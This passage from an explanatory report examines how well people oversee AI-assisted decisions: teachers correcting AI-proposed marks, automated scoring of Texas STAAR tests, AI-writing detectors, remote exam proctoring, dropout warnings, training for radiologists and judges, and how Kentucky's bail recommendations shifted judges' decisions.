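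*Why do experts miss AI's errors?* (Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos, 2026) tested whether teachers correct a mark that is plainly wrong. The researchers showed each of 1,339 teachers in Greece a pupil's five-part exercise, a list of which parts were right, and a proposed mark of 5 out of 10. Either four parts were right, so the work deserved 8, or only one was, so it deserved 2. The researchers randomly told teachers that the 5 came from an AI or from a colleague. The proposed mark was always three marks out, and the table shows how far out the teachers' own marks were on average.

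| Supposed source of the 5 | Work deserved 8 | Work deserved 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A colleague | 1.38 | 1.93 |
| An AI | 1.58 | 1.81 |

If we attribute the remaining error to the proposed mark, it moved teachers on average roughly half to two-thirds of the way from the right mark to the wrong one, even though they could find the right mark by counting. The averages don't show whether most teachers chose a mark in between or some kept the proposed 5 while others corrected it fully.

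When the 5 was too harsh, teachers left more of the error in place if they thought an AI had made it, a difference of 14% in the raw averages and 22% after statistical adjustment. When the 5 was too generous, the AI label made no significant difference. But teachers corrected generous marks less than harsh ones, whoever they thought had given them, perhaps because they disliked taking marks away from a pupil. This difference was larger than the effect of the AI label.

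The experiment had no group of teachers who marked without seeing a proposed mark, so it can't separate anchoring from other reasons for missing the right answer. For example, some teachers may give credit for effort and would have given the weak work more than 2 anyway. Goulas, Megalokonomou and Tajali (2026), in *Teacher Biases and AI*, registered a trial that includes teachers with no AI, which could help to separate these explanations. The exercise was also simpler than most marking. A teacher marking a real essay has no list of correct answers, so she might rely on the AI more, or trust her own reading more.

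The AI label had its clearest effect on harsh marks among teachers who were under 51, had a postgraduate degree, taught humanities or felt confident with technology. The differences between groups are uncertain, but they are a reason not to assume that a school's keenest AI users will be its best reviewers.

In the Cambridge study, language models marked the best essays too low, so an examiner who only partly corrects the AI's mark could leave a strong student with the wrong result. Suppose an essay deserves 73 and the AI proposes 66. An examiner who corrects half of the error gives 69.5, and the student misses a first, which starts at 70. Neither study tested this combination of low AI marks and partial correction.

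Time is another difficulty. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) asked 12 experienced graders to check an AI's marks on 82 answers in 20 minutes, or about 15 seconds each. Most began by re-marking every answer, then decided this was inefficient and that they couldn't finish in time. Some proposed checking only answers with zero or full marks, unusual answers, or cases where a few points would decide whether a student failed. One grader felt bad about lowering the AI's marks, because the student would otherwise have kept the points. The researchers did not report how many of the AI's errors the graders caught.

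Students may also want a teacher to read their work for reasons unrelated to accuracy. One teacher quoted in *Implementation Considerations for Automated AI Grading of Student Work* (2025) asked a class whether the AI could grade everything, and they all said no. "They want me to see their jokes and emotions," the teacher said. These students wouldn't be satisfied with a teacher who quickly approved the AI's mark, even if the mark were right.

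### What England's exam regulator allows

Ofqual (2024) does not let exam boards use AI as the only marker, because its rules require human judgment in marking decisions and because it thinks bias, inaccuracy and a lack of transparency could make results unfair. It updated this policy paper in July 2026 but said its regulatory approach "remains the same", according to BATOD's *Update to Ofqual's approach to regulating the use of artificial intelligence*.

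The ban on using AI as the sole marker leaves open how much a person must do. An examiner could confirm a proposed mark in seconds, and Williamson lists the amount of human involvement needed for accountability as an unsettled question for regulators. A board could have a person re-mark every script, re-mark a sample, or only monitor statistics for each exam question. Statistics could reveal a general bias like the 0.68 marks above if the board has some human marks for comparison, but they wouldn't identify an unusual script that the software misread.

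Ofqual is most encouraging about using AI to check human marking. An examiner marks first, and the software flags marks that look wrong for someone to reconsider. The AI can't anchor the examiner's first mark, but the person who reconsiders it could still defer to the software. This approach saves less work, because a person still has to mark every script.

Scoring software can also miss obvious faults. Williamson cites research in which scoring engines built on BERT, an early language model, gave undeserved credit to answers with shuffled words, off-topic essays, and on-topic nonsense in complex language. An examiner would spot these faults immediately if she read the script, but not if she saw only the mark and a fluent justification for it.

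### Texas, where most scores go out without human review

Texas has gone much further, using an automated engine since December 2023 to score written answers in its STAAR school tests. The engine imitates scores that people gave to thousands of earlier answers, and officials stress that it does not learn from one answer to the next. People review about a quarter of the scores, according to Bot Mutiny's *Texas STAAR Rescoring Requests Nearly Triple as Schools Challenge Computer Grading* (2026). For the rest, the main human check happens only if someone later requests it.

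More and more schools are asking. Menchaca (2026), in *STAAR rescoring requests from Texas schools triple in one year*, reported on the state's figures for reading tests:

| Spring | Requests to rescore |
|---|---|
| 2024 | 2,758 |
| 2025 | 21,620 |
| 2026 | 64,489 |

People did all the rescoring in 2026 and raised more than 13,300 scores, about one for every five requests. Menchaca (2026) reports in *11 Texas districts, campuses to see A-F ratings increase* that rescoring also improved the state's ratings of some schools.

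These numbers don't show that the engine is worse than human scorers. The engine had given 58% of the scores that were raised, and people had given 42%. If people gave about a quarter of the challenged scores, as they did of scores overall, then their challenged scores were raised more than twice as often as the engine's (roughly 35% against 16%). That comparison is weak evidence, because schools choose which scores to challenge and people may get the harder answers to score. Two careful readers will sometimes give the same essay different marks, so a raised score doesn't always mean that the first one was a mistake.

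Appeals also reveal only scores that are too low, because schools have no reason to challenge generous ones. A pupil who can't write a clear paragraph but gets too high a score may therefore miss out on help. The state could find such cases by having people rescore a random sample.

The state says that marking by hand would need four to five times as many scorers. The engine may be accurate enough to justify avoiding that serious cost. But a pupil's chance of having a wrong score corrected then depends partly on whether her school notices the problem and asks for a correction.

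### Detecting AI-written work

An AI-writing detector typically returns a percentage or a label such as "likely AI-generated". The teacher is supposed to find out whether the student wrote the work and whether any use of AI broke the rules. The detector can't determine the second, because some assignments permit AI.

Suppose 1,000 students write their own essays and an AI detector has a false positive rate of 2%. It wrongly flags 20 of them. If another 100 students use AI and the detector catches 80, the teacher has 100 flagged essays, and one in five was written by the student. If only 20 students use AI and the detector catches 16, she has 36 flagged essays, and students wrote more than half of them. The likelihood that a flagged student cheated therefore depends partly on how many students used AI, and a false positive rate of 2% doesn't mean that it is 98%.

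The false positive rate can also be far higher for some students. Liang, Yuksekgonul and colleagues (2023), in *GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers*, ran seven detectors on 91 essays written by people taking an English-language test. On average, the detectors labelled 61% of the essays as AI-generated. Detectors have changed since then, but a school still needs a false positive rate for students like its own, not just the vendor's average.

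A teacher can check a flagged essay by rereading it, but people aren't good at spotting AI writing this way. In *A real-world test of artificial intelligence infiltration of a university examinations system* (2024), Scarfe, Watcham and colleagues submitted AI-written exam answers under invented student names at the University of Reading. The markers didn't know about the test, and 94% of the submissions went undetected. This was ordinary marking, though, and a teacher who has just seen a flag would look harder.

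*AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) asked university admissions staff to rate how likely it was that an essay was AI-written. Classifications by GPTZero, a commercial detector, matched the staff's judgments for 70% of the essays they thought were human-written and 68% of those they thought were AI-written. GPTZero can be wrong, so these figures don't show how accurate the staff were. Essays that staff thought were very likely AI-written also got markedly lower quality ratings. Weak writing might explain some of that, but a student could lose marks because staff suspect AI use without saying so, and would have no chance to respond.

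The results below compare two ways of checking the 100 flagged essays. In the first, a teacher rereads each essay and is assumed, generously, to be right 70% of the time, whether the essay is honest or not. In the second, the teacher asks each student for evidence of how they wrote the essay, such as drafts, notes or the document's edit history. This assumes that 90% of honest students can provide convincing evidence and 10% of the others can fake it.

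| Check | Honest students cleared, of 20 | AI users cleared, of 80 |
|---|---|---|
| Rereading the essay | 14 | 24 |
| Evidence of how the student wrote it | 18 | 8 |

Even the figures for rereading are too optimistic, because they are calculated as if the teacher's mistakes were unrelated to the detector's. The detector flagged the 20 honest essays because their even, predictable wording resembles AI writing, and that wording is likely to make the teacher suspicious too. Rereading therefore mostly repeats the detector's test, much as a radiologist can count one shadow twice when she and the AI both rely on it.

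To clear a student, a teacher needs evidence from outside the text. An edit history that shows hours of false starts and rewritten paragraphs is good evidence, though a determined cheat could type out an AI's essay slowly. The teacher can also ask the student to explain an argument, say why she chose a source, or write a paragraph on the same topic under supervision. Earlier work written in class helps if it has the same style. None of this is conclusive. Honest students can lose their notes or explain themselves badly when nervous, so a missing draft or a poor explanation shouldn't be treated as proof of cheating.

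Ofqual's chief regulator, Sir Ian Bauckham, warned in November 2026 that students in England who use AI for coursework without disclosing it could lose an entire GCSE or A-level (Tes, *Ofqual*, 2026). A student wrongly found to have done this could face the same penalty, so a detector's flag is a reason to talk to the student but is too weak to decide the case.

### Watching remote exams

Remote monitoring software records a student through a webcam and flags events such as the student looking away from the screen, or a second face or voice in the room. A reviewer is supposed to watch the recording and decide whether the student was cheating, but the recording often doesn't show enough to tell. For example, a student who keeps looking to the left may be reading notes or looking out of a window.

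*On the Efficacy of Online Proctoring using Proctorio* (Bergmans, Bouali and colleagues, 2021) is one of the few tests of both the software and the reviewer. Thirty computer science students at a Dutch university sat an exam, and the researchers had asked six of them to cheat. The software flagged none of the six, and a person who checked independently caught one. The sample was tiny and the students knew more about computers than most, so the result can't give a general catch rate. But it shows why a reviewer shouldn't watch only the flagged clips, since she would never see the cheating that the software missed. This is the same omission error that left cancers unreported in the mammogram studies.

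Sometimes nobody watches even the clips that monitoring software flags. ProctorU, an American monitoring company, announced in 2021 that it would stop selling monitoring by software alone, saying that schools and testing bodies reviewed only about one in ten of the sessions its software had flagged. Most of these institutions nominally had a human check but weren't using it. An ignored flag may not harm the student, but an institution that ignores flags has little reason to record students in their bedrooms.

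Ofqual told exam boards in December 2023 that using AI as the only remote invigilator was unlikely to comply with its rules. That still appears to be its position after the July 2026 update, according to RM's *The implications of Ofqual's AI policy update for digital assessment*. RM, which sells such systems, describes one in which an AI agent monitors the exam and can intervene, with a process for calling in a person. The person is therefore on the loop, and the exam board would need to know how often the agent misses cheats and how often it interrupts honest students, because an interruption during a timed exam can harm a student before anyone can review it.

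### Warning that a pupil may drop out

Wisconsin's Dropout Early Warning System applies machine learning to data such as test scores, attendance and disciplinary records to estimate how likely pupils in the middle grades are to finish high school on time. Twice a year, schools receive a list that labels each pupil as low, moderate or high risk. Staff are supposed to compare the label with what they know about the pupil and decide whether she needs help, such as tutoring or a talk with a counsellor.

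*False Alarm*, an investigation by The Markup (Feathers, 2023), reported that nearly three-quarters of the pupils whom the system expected not to graduate on time did graduate on time. These false alarms were more common for Black and Hispanic pupils than for white pupils. The high-risk label can still help schools decide whom to support, because about one in four pupils with the label doesn't graduate on time, compared with about one in ten Wisconsin pupils overall. Some apparent false alarms may be pupils who stayed in school because of that support. The danger is that a teacher sees the label and expects less of the pupil.

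Perdomo, Britton and colleagues (2023) evaluated the system in *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools*, using nearly a decade of records, and found that it accurately sorted pupils by risk. To see whether the labels helped, they compared pupils just on either side of a cut-off, who were almost identical except that one group got a more serious label. The system may have raised graduation rates by a few per cent, but the researchers couldn't rule out that it had no effect.

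The researchers also argue that the state could target help just as efficiently without individual predictions, even if those predictions were highly accurate and the help worked. Much of the difference in risk lies between schools and districts, so the state could direct help using only facts about pupils' surroundings. It could, for example, pay for extra tutors throughout the schools with the lowest graduation rates, without labelling any pupil.

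The study doesn't measure how often teachers disagreed with a label, or whether they were right to. A teacher who knows that a pupil missed school because of a broken leg can reasonably ignore a warning, and one who knows that a pupil labelled low-risk has trouble at home can offer help. But a teacher can do little with a correct warning if her school has no tutors or counsellors, and that depends on how the state and district spend their money.

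## Can people be trained to override well?

In the experiments so far, reviewers erred in opposite directions. Radiologists reading mammograms followed wrong suggestions, while dermatologists, and most bail judges in the mid-Atlantic city, rejected advice that was better than their own judgment. Training that only makes people more suspicious would help the radiologists but make the others' decisions worse. Useful training has to help reviewers catch more of the AI's errors without leading them to override many more of its correct outputs.

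A reviewer needs three abilities, and each calls for different training. She has to know where the tool tends to go wrong, notice when a tool that used to work has begun to fail, and still be able to decide without it. A radiologist could know that a tool misses small bleeds but not notice that a software update has made it miss large ones. Most of the evidence comes from medicine and concerns AI that classifies images or sounds, or language models that suggest diagnoses. The courts discussed near the end instead use simple points tables.

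### Learning where the tool is weak

Warnings about automation bias are the simplest form of training, and they have a poor record. The warnings that Wisconsin's court ordered in *Loomis* didn't change lay people's bail decisions in an experiment, and a warning didn't stop clinicians from following wrong AI answers on knee scans. Longer training also leaves errors. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, all the physicians had 20 hours of training, but those who received some flawed recommendations put the right diagnosis first in only 76% of cases, compared with 91% for those who received only sound ones. The training may have reduced automation bias, which the study couldn't test without an untrained group, but it clearly didn't eliminate it.

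From a general warning, a reviewer learns that the tool is sometimes wrong, but not when. Suppose a tool that looks for bleeding in head scans is wrong on 200 of 10,000 scans, and half of those errors fall among the 500 scans of patients who have had brain surgery. A radiologist who catches 60% of errors and overturns 5% of correct outputs would correct 120 outputs and spoil 490 if she overrode at those rates everywhere. If she overrode the tool only on the post-surgery scans, she would correct 60 and spoil 20. Knowing about those patients would turn her from a harmful reviewer into a useful one, even though she reads scans no better than before. (She should still override the tool elsewhere when she sees something decisive.)

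To find such weak spots, a hospital would run the tool on its own past scans, compare the outputs with the final diagnoses, and count both kinds of error for each type of patient and scanner. Staff would then get a page describing the few groups on which the tool did worst, with an example image of each. No one has tested whether clinicians who read such a page make better decisions.

Software can also flag doubtful cases as they arise, so that reviewers don't have to remember the weak spots. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* tested this with 72 physicians with AI training, who diagnosed six written cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. The researchers had planted serious errors in the recommendations for three of the cases. One group saw only the recommendations. The other also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and, for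 each case, an accuracy rating and a coloured traffic light. The researchers derived the rating and the light by averaging the outputs of three language models from different families.

The physicians with the traffic light scored 7.6 percentage points higher (plausible range 1.4 to 13.9). But they may have just followed the light without getting better at spotting errors themselves. The method also works only if the other models don't make the same mistake as the first, and a planted error may be easier for them to detect than one that many models make.

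Practice on seeded errors, which are known mistakes placed among the tool's outputs, aims to improve the reviewer herself. A trainer collects old cases with established answers, leaves most of the tool's outputs correct and makes some wrong. The trainee reviews each case as she would at work and commits to a decision before learning the right answer and what should have alerted her to any error. The trainer has to count the errors the trainee catches separately from the correct outputs she wrongly overrides, because a trainee who rejected everything would catch every error.

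Bahner, Hüper and Manzey (2008), in *Misuse of automated decision aids*, studied 24 people running a simulated industrial process with an automated aid. Those who had experienced rare failures of the aid during training later checked its advice more thoroughly, though the training did not eliminate insufficient checking. In medicine, such training is mostly at the proposal or pilot stage. Nguyen, Krishtopaytis and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis*, recommend simulations with deliberately wrong AI advice. *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI* (2026) describes a pilot in which second-year medical students heard a lecture on AI's limits and then worked through a diagnostic exercise with a chatbot.

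Feedback doesn't guarantee learning, either. The nurses and physicians in the study by Choudhury and colleagues got feedback after every case and still accepted half of the wrong recommendations. In the *Loomis* experiment, feedback combined with payment and strong warnings didn't make people better at choosing when to depart from the advice. Practice sets also contain far more errors than a good tool makes. A trainee who has seen one wrong output in five may return to work too suspicious of the tool, so it would make sense to end each session with a run of cases in which the tool errs at its real rate.

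### Deciding before seeing the AI's answer

Cognitive forcing is a procedure that makes reviewers think for themselves when they decide. In its best-known form, the reviewer records her own judgment, then sees the AI's answer and may revise hers.

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested this form and two others: a 30-second wait before the AI's suggestion appeared, and a button people had to press to see it. The 199 online participants looked at photos of meals, picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrate, and chose a substitute. A simulated AI got the ingredient wrong in a quarter of the questions. The table pools the results for the three forms.

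| | No AI | AI with explanation | AI with cognitive forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picked the right ingredient, all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Picked the right ingredient when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |

Cognitive forcing reduced over-reliance, but when the AI was wrong, people still did far worse than those who had no AI. Their overall score hardly changed, so they must also have used correct suggestions slightly less. The averages imply that their accuracy when the AI was right fell from about 72% to 67%. The three forms of cognitive forcing didn't differ significantly, so the experiment doesn't show that judging first works best. People gave the lowest ratings to the designs that reduced over-reliance most, so a hospital that introduces one should expect complaints.

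Professionals reacted in a similar way. In *Who Goes First?*, Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022) asked 19 veterinary radiologists to look for 33 possible findings in each of 40 X-rays of dogs. Eleven saw the AI's answers from the start, and eight saw them only after making their own judgments. When the AI flagged a finding, the first group reported it 71% of the time and the second group 65%.

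The radiologists who judged first agreed with the AI less often, both when it was right and when it was wrong. On the findings with the least disputed answers, they were right 66% of the time when the AI was wrong, compared with 62% for the other group. When the AI was right, they were right 94% of the time, compared with 96% for the other group. Because the AI was usually right, judging first brought no overall gain, but it didn't take longer either. The eight radiologists revised only 70 of their 10,560 answers, and when an answer conflicted with the AI's, they kept it about 95% of the time. Judging first seems to have reduced deference mainly because people stick with what they have already written down.

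Results with language models are mixed too. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* reports that even physicians deferred strongly when they saw a model's explanation before forming a view. But *From Tool to Teammate* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2025) found no overall benefit from forming a view first. In the study, 70 American physicians used a customised version of GPT-4. Those who saw its analysis first scored 85%, while those who formed a view first scored 75% on their own and 82% after consulting it. The three-point difference could be due to chance, but the physicians who saw the analysis first did significantly better on the final diagnosis and next steps.

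Everett and colleagues instructed the model to analyse each case independently. But physicians who judged first pasted in their own answers along with the case, and the transcripts suggested that the model's analysis leaned towards those answers. A clinician who wants an independent second opinion should withhold her own answer until the model has replied.

Judging first therefore gives the reviewer's opinion more weight. This improves accuracy if she is right more often than the AI when they disagree, and reduces it if the AI is right more often.

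### Noticing that the tool has begun to fail

A tool that has worked for months can deteriorate, as Epic's sepsis model did when the pandemic changed the mix of patients. Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues simulated such a failure in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* (2026). They had 30 physicians and 18 final-year medical students classify 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal with an AI's help. The participants read that the AI had been 96% accurate in validation, but the researchers had set its answers to be right on nine of the first ten recordings, six of the second ten, five of the third ten and none of the last ten. For the last ten, the screen also showed a different recording from the one being played, as an extra clue that something was wrong.

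Half the physicians saw the AI's answer before they listened. The other half classified each sound, saw the AI's answer, and could then change their own. Across both groups, accuracy fell from 81% on the first ten recordings to 58% on the last ten. Schlicker and colleagues propose two standards for successful oversight: the person and the AI together should beat the AI alone, or should at least do no worse than the person alone. The physicians failed the first standard at the start, when the AI alone was right 90% of the time. They failed the second after that. The answers physicians gave before seeing the AI's stayed about equally accurate throughout, so they were giving up correct answers as the AI got worse.

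Only six of the 48 (12.5%) volunteered afterwards that the system had got worse. When the researchers asked directly about changes in the system, 37.5% said it had become less reliable.

Judging the recordings before seeing the AI's answer did not protect physicians from its errors. On the last ten recordings, where every AI answer was wrong, physicians who judged first were right 52% of the time, which is about chance, while those who saw the AI's answer first were right 65% of the time. The difference between the groups changed significantly during the experiment, but the 12.5-point gap at the end is less than twice its standard error, so I wouldn't conclude that judging first does harm. The physicians might also have reacted to the mismatched displays rather than to the wrong answers. Still, the result makes a large benefit from judging first unlikely in this setting.

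Judging first had reduced over-reliance among the lay participants and the veterinary radiologists in the earlier experiments. The most likely explanation for the different result in the heart-sound experiment is how people responded when the AI contradicted them. The veterinary radiologists, who had a median of nine years' experience, nearly always kept their answers. Almost half of the heart-sound participants had no professional experience, and on average the participants rated their listening skills as middling. They became less confident in their first answers during the experiment, even though those answers were no less accurate. Schlicker and colleagues suggest that the advertised 96% made them doubt themselves instead of the AI. The earlier experiments also mixed the AI's errors in with correct answers and never showed people ten wrong answers in a row.

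Deferring was reasonable given what the physicians had read. Suppose a physician is right 80% of the time, believes the AI is right 96% of the time, and makes mistakes unrelated to the AI's. When they disagree, either the AI is right and she is wrong (0.96 × 0.20 = 0.192) or she is right and the AI is wrong (0.04 × 0.80 = 0.032). The odds are six to one in the AI's favour. Writing down her own answer first doesn't change those odds, so she should still defer in each case.

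The number of disagreements should have alerted her. For the same physician, this is how often she and the AI would disagree:

| Share of AI answers that are right | Expected disagreements in ten cases |
|---|---|
| 96% (as advertised) | 2.2 |
| 90% | 2.6 |
| 60% | 4.4 |
| 50% | 5.0 |
| 0% | 8.0 |

An organization can count how often reviewers disagree with the AI without knowing the right answers, as long as it records the reviewers' judgments before they see the AI's. A hospital department, for example, could add up the disagreements each week and investigate if they doubled. A rise could mean that the tool had got worse, but also that the patients had changed or the reviewers were tired, so it would be a reason to look into the tool before deciding whether to switch it off. The trials above didn't test this use of first judgments, but it may be a better reason to record them than any effect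 on individual decisions.

### Keeping the skill to decide alone

Reviewers who rely on a system for long enough may lose the ability to do the work themselves, a problem called deskilling. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to look for growths in the bowel, including adenomas, which can turn into cancer. AI tools mark suspected growths on the live video. A meta-analysis of 20 trials found that these tools raise the share of examinations that find at least one adenoma, known as the adenoma detection rate, by about eight percentage points.

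Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, compared colonoscopies done without AI before and after four Polish centres introduced an AI tool at the end of 2021. The centres used the tool on some days but not others. Doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 unaided examinations in the three months before its introduction, and in 22.4% of 648 in the three months after. The 19 doctors had 27.6 years of experience on average, and each had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

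The study compared two periods rather than randomly exposing only some doctors to AI, so anything else that changed between the periods could have caused the fall. The later patients were slightly younger and more were men, but the fall remained after the researchers adjusted for age and sex. In 37% of cases, the records didn't give the reason for the examination. Detection of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, did not fall. Sánchez classifies results from such designs as signals that need further testing.

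Three months also seems a short time to lose a skill built over decades. The doctors may instead have searched less actively because they had got used to a box appearing around anything suspicious. The effect on patients would be the same, but a change in habits might be easier to reverse than a loss of ability.

A Norwegian trial found no deskilling. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had AI, while they used it, and after the researchers took it away. The table shows how often the doctors found a polyp at least 5 mm across.

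| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced (7) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced (6) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

AI helped the inexperienced doctors while they had access to it. Afterwards, neither group's performance differed significantly from its starting level. The inexperienced doctors' apparent lasting gain largely disappears after adjusting for differences between them, because three of the seven performed 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase.

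This is reassuring but not conclusive. The results for the experienced doctors are compatible with a fall of about five percentage points. AI had not helped those doctors, so they may never have come to rely on it. The Norwegian doctors also knew that the AI was gone, while the Polish doctors alternated between days with and without it. An editorial, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, describes another colonoscopy study, by Okumura and colleagues, as a further reassuring signal.

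The Polish study gives some reason to doubt that regular practice without AI is enough to maintain doctors' skills. Nearly half of the examinations counted after AI was introduced (648 of 1,382) were already unaided, and detection still fell. Practising without AI can also mean that doctors miss adenomas they would otherwise have found. If AI raises the detection rate by eight percentage points, then in every 100 examinations without it, about eight people leave with no adenoma found when the doctor would have found at least one with AI.

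Practice on archived scans or videos avoids that problem. The doctor works without AI, then compares her answers with the known results. On an ordinary unaided day, she wouldn't find out which growths she had missed. Archived cases are also better for measuring skill. To detect a fall from 28% to 22% reliably, a hospital would need about 820 unaided examinations before and 820 after, more than all 19 Polish doctors together performed in either period. With a test set in which half the cases contain a growth, it would need far fewer. Schlicker and colleagues suggest that judging first might also preserve skill, because the doctor makes a complete decision every time, but their experiment was too short to test this.

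### Why judges rarely learn from their overrides

A surgeon or a pathologist can often tell a radiologist within days whether her reading was right. A bail judge who releases a man against the tool's advice waits weeks or months to learn whether he returns to court, and he may appear before a different judge. If she detains him instead, she never learns whether he would have returned.

She also makes too few overrides to learn much from them. In the mid-Atlantic city, the average judge decided about 610 cases in three and a half years. At the city's overall rates, she would have overridden the tool about 53 times to release someone and 62 times to detain someone. Even if she learned how all 53 releases had turned out, and 30% had gone badly, the margin of error would be about 12 percentage points either way, too wide to show whether those overrides were any good.

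Most of the news that reaches judges is bad, and the less accurate judges in that city overreacted to it. Even complete reports on released defendants would include a judge's harmful releases but none of her needless detentions, so a judge who learned only from them would tend to become harsher.

A court could give more useful feedback as follows:

1. When a judge overrides the tool, she notes whether she doubts the forecast, and because of which fact, or accepts the forecast but disagrees with the policy.
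2. When the case ends, staff record whether the person attended every hearing and whether police arrested him again.
3. Twice a year, the court reports the results for all its judges together, sorted by risk score and by reason for the override. The report gives the number of people who did well next to the number who didn't.
4. For people whom judges detained, an analyst estimates the missing outcomes from lenient judges' records, as Angelova and colleagues did. The report gives this estimate as a range.

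A judge would learn from the pooled results which reasons for overriding tend to be sound, but not how accurate her own overrides were. A report like this could have shown the less accurate judges in the mid-Atlantic city, for example, that an out-of-state address predicted little.

Judges could get quicker feedback by practicing on past cases. A judge would read the file, predict what happened, see the score, decide, and then learn the outcome. The exercise would have to be limited to defendants whom courts released, and the trainer should tell judges this, or they may conclude that defendants in general are safer than they are.

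### A programme for one hospital unit and one court

The evidence would justify a modest training programme for a radiology unit that uses AI to find bleeding in head scans, and for a bail court that uses a points table, though much of the programme would be an experiment.

| Aim | Radiology unit | Bail court | State of the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Know the weak spots | A page on the types of scan where the tool errs most, based on local records | A page on what the score leaves out, and how often people with each score miss court locally | Untested in both; general warnings do little |
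| Practise overriding | 60 old scans, 12 with a wrong AI output, with feedback after each | 50 past cases of released defendants, with feedback after each | A small industrial simulation supports it; untested with radiologists and judges, and feedback had mixed results with lay people |
| Judge first | On half of shifts, chosen at random, radiologists record a reading before they see the AI's | Judges note their likely decision before they see the score | Mixed in medicine; untested with judges |
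| Notice failure | A weekly count of disagreements with the AI | A report on pooled outcomes twice a year | Untested in both |
| Keep the skill | A monthly session on archived scans without AI | A few past cases a month without the score | Untested as a remedy, though useful for measuring skill |

The local error counts should come first, because the practice set and the page on weak spots both depend on them. If the radiology unit chooses the judge-first shifts at random, it can find out whether the procedure works for its own staff, which the published trials can't show. Radiologists and judges should take a short test on old cases before the programme begins and again six months later. The test should score the errors they catch separately from the correct outputs they wrongly override. If people override more often but don't get better at choosing when, the unit or the court should drop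 that part of the training.

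## What gives clinicians and officials the power to disagree?

A radiologist who knows exactly where an AI tool fails may still sign a report she thinks is wrong. She may have no time to argue, expect trouble from her manager, or worry how a court would treat her if she rejected the AI's answer and was wrong. Training can't remove these pressures, because they come from the time and risk involved in disagreeing.

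Legal Theory Blog's *Silva Urdaneta on Effective Human Oversight and Fault-Based Civil Liability* (2026) summarises an article on Spanish and French law that sets four conditions for real control over an AI-assisted decision. The person must have the relevant information, a working understanding of the system, a realistic chance to contradict it, and the power to intervene. Training mostly helps with understanding. The evidence on the other three conditions comes mainly from bail courts that use points tables and from simulated lawsuits over AI that reads scans.

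### When agreeing is quicker

Suppose a doctor checks 60 AI outputs in a shift. She can accept one with a click, but has to spend 90 seconds explaining each rejection. If 15 outputs deserve rejection, explaining them all takes more than 20 minutes, so a busy doctor will start overriding only the worst ones. The more errors the tool makes, the more time doctors who notice them have to spend on explanations.

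Many institutions ask for extra work only from reviewers who disagree. Judges in New Jersey must explain why they depart from the bail recommendation, hotline workers in Allegheny County need a supervisor's approval to disagree, and a Spanish officer who raises a woman's risk level creates protection work for colleagues.

Judges in Kentucky's bail courts had to give a reason when they rejected a recommendation to release someone without money bail, but this requirement was about as light as possible, since a few words over the phone, such as "flight risk", were enough. Judges still demanded money bail in roughly half of the cases where the state advised against it. Such a light requirement evidently doesn't deter many judges, though having to fill in a long form or get a supervisor's approval might.

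### Kentucky's judges and the blame for a bad release

People can usually blame a judge only for being too lenient, because nobody learns how a jailed defendant would have behaved if released. *Who decides?* (McKay, 2025) describes a Kentucky man arrested on drug, traffic and gun charges in 2018 who couldn't pay $7,500 and spent 83 days in jail before his trial. Nothing that happened during that time could have shown that the judge was wrong.

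*The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2025) used a change in Kentucky's law to test whether a recommendation alters decisions by shifting this blame. The state scored defendants on a twelve-question checklist worth up to 24 points, with 7 points for a pending case. Within a day of the booking, a court officer phoned the judge, described the case, and could say whether the score was low (0 to 5), moderate (6 to 13) or high (14 to 24). The judge then decided in a few minutes.

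In June 2011 Kentucky's legislature, which wanted to shrink the jail population, began recommending release without money bail for everyone with a low or moderate score. It made no recommendation for high scores. The scoring checklist did not change, so judges got a new recommendation based on the same prediction.

In Albright's model, a judge demands money bail when:

chance of misconduct if released × blame for it > chance that bail keeps the defendant in jail × cost of jailing him

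Suppose bail would keep half of such defendants in jail, and the judge gives jailing someone a weight of 2 and a release that goes wrong a weight of 10. The expected weight of jailing under bail is 1, so she demands bail once the chance of misconduct passes 10%. If the recommendation shifts 4 of the 10 units to the legislature as blame, a bad release weighs only 6 for her, and the threshold rises to about 17%. She will now release a man with a 15% chance of misconduct, although her estimate of his risk hasn't changed. If recommendations worked only by informing judges, the new law should have changed nothing, because judges could already hear the risk level.

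The law changed their decisions. Before it, 31% of people with low and moderate scores were released without money bail, and that share rose by 15 percentage points relative to the trend for people with high scores. Albright also compared defendants who scored 13, and so got the recommendation, with those who scored 14 and didn't. People who scored 13 had already been released somewhat more often before the law, partly because of their milder label, so she subtracted the gap before the law (6.5 points) from the gap after it (12.7 points). That left an effect of 6.2 points, compared with a release rate of 16% for people who scored 14.

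The law also required officers to mention the risk level, which they may previously have skipped, so the recommendation may not explain the whole change. Albright estimates that judges had already used the risk level in about 80% of cases. After allowing for the other cases, she estimates that the recommendation itself raised lenient decisions near the line by 30 to 40%. She also looked at people arrested for misdemeanours who had no risk factors. Judges could hardly have learned anything new about them from the label "low risk", but their release rate rose by about 15 percentage points, from 66%.

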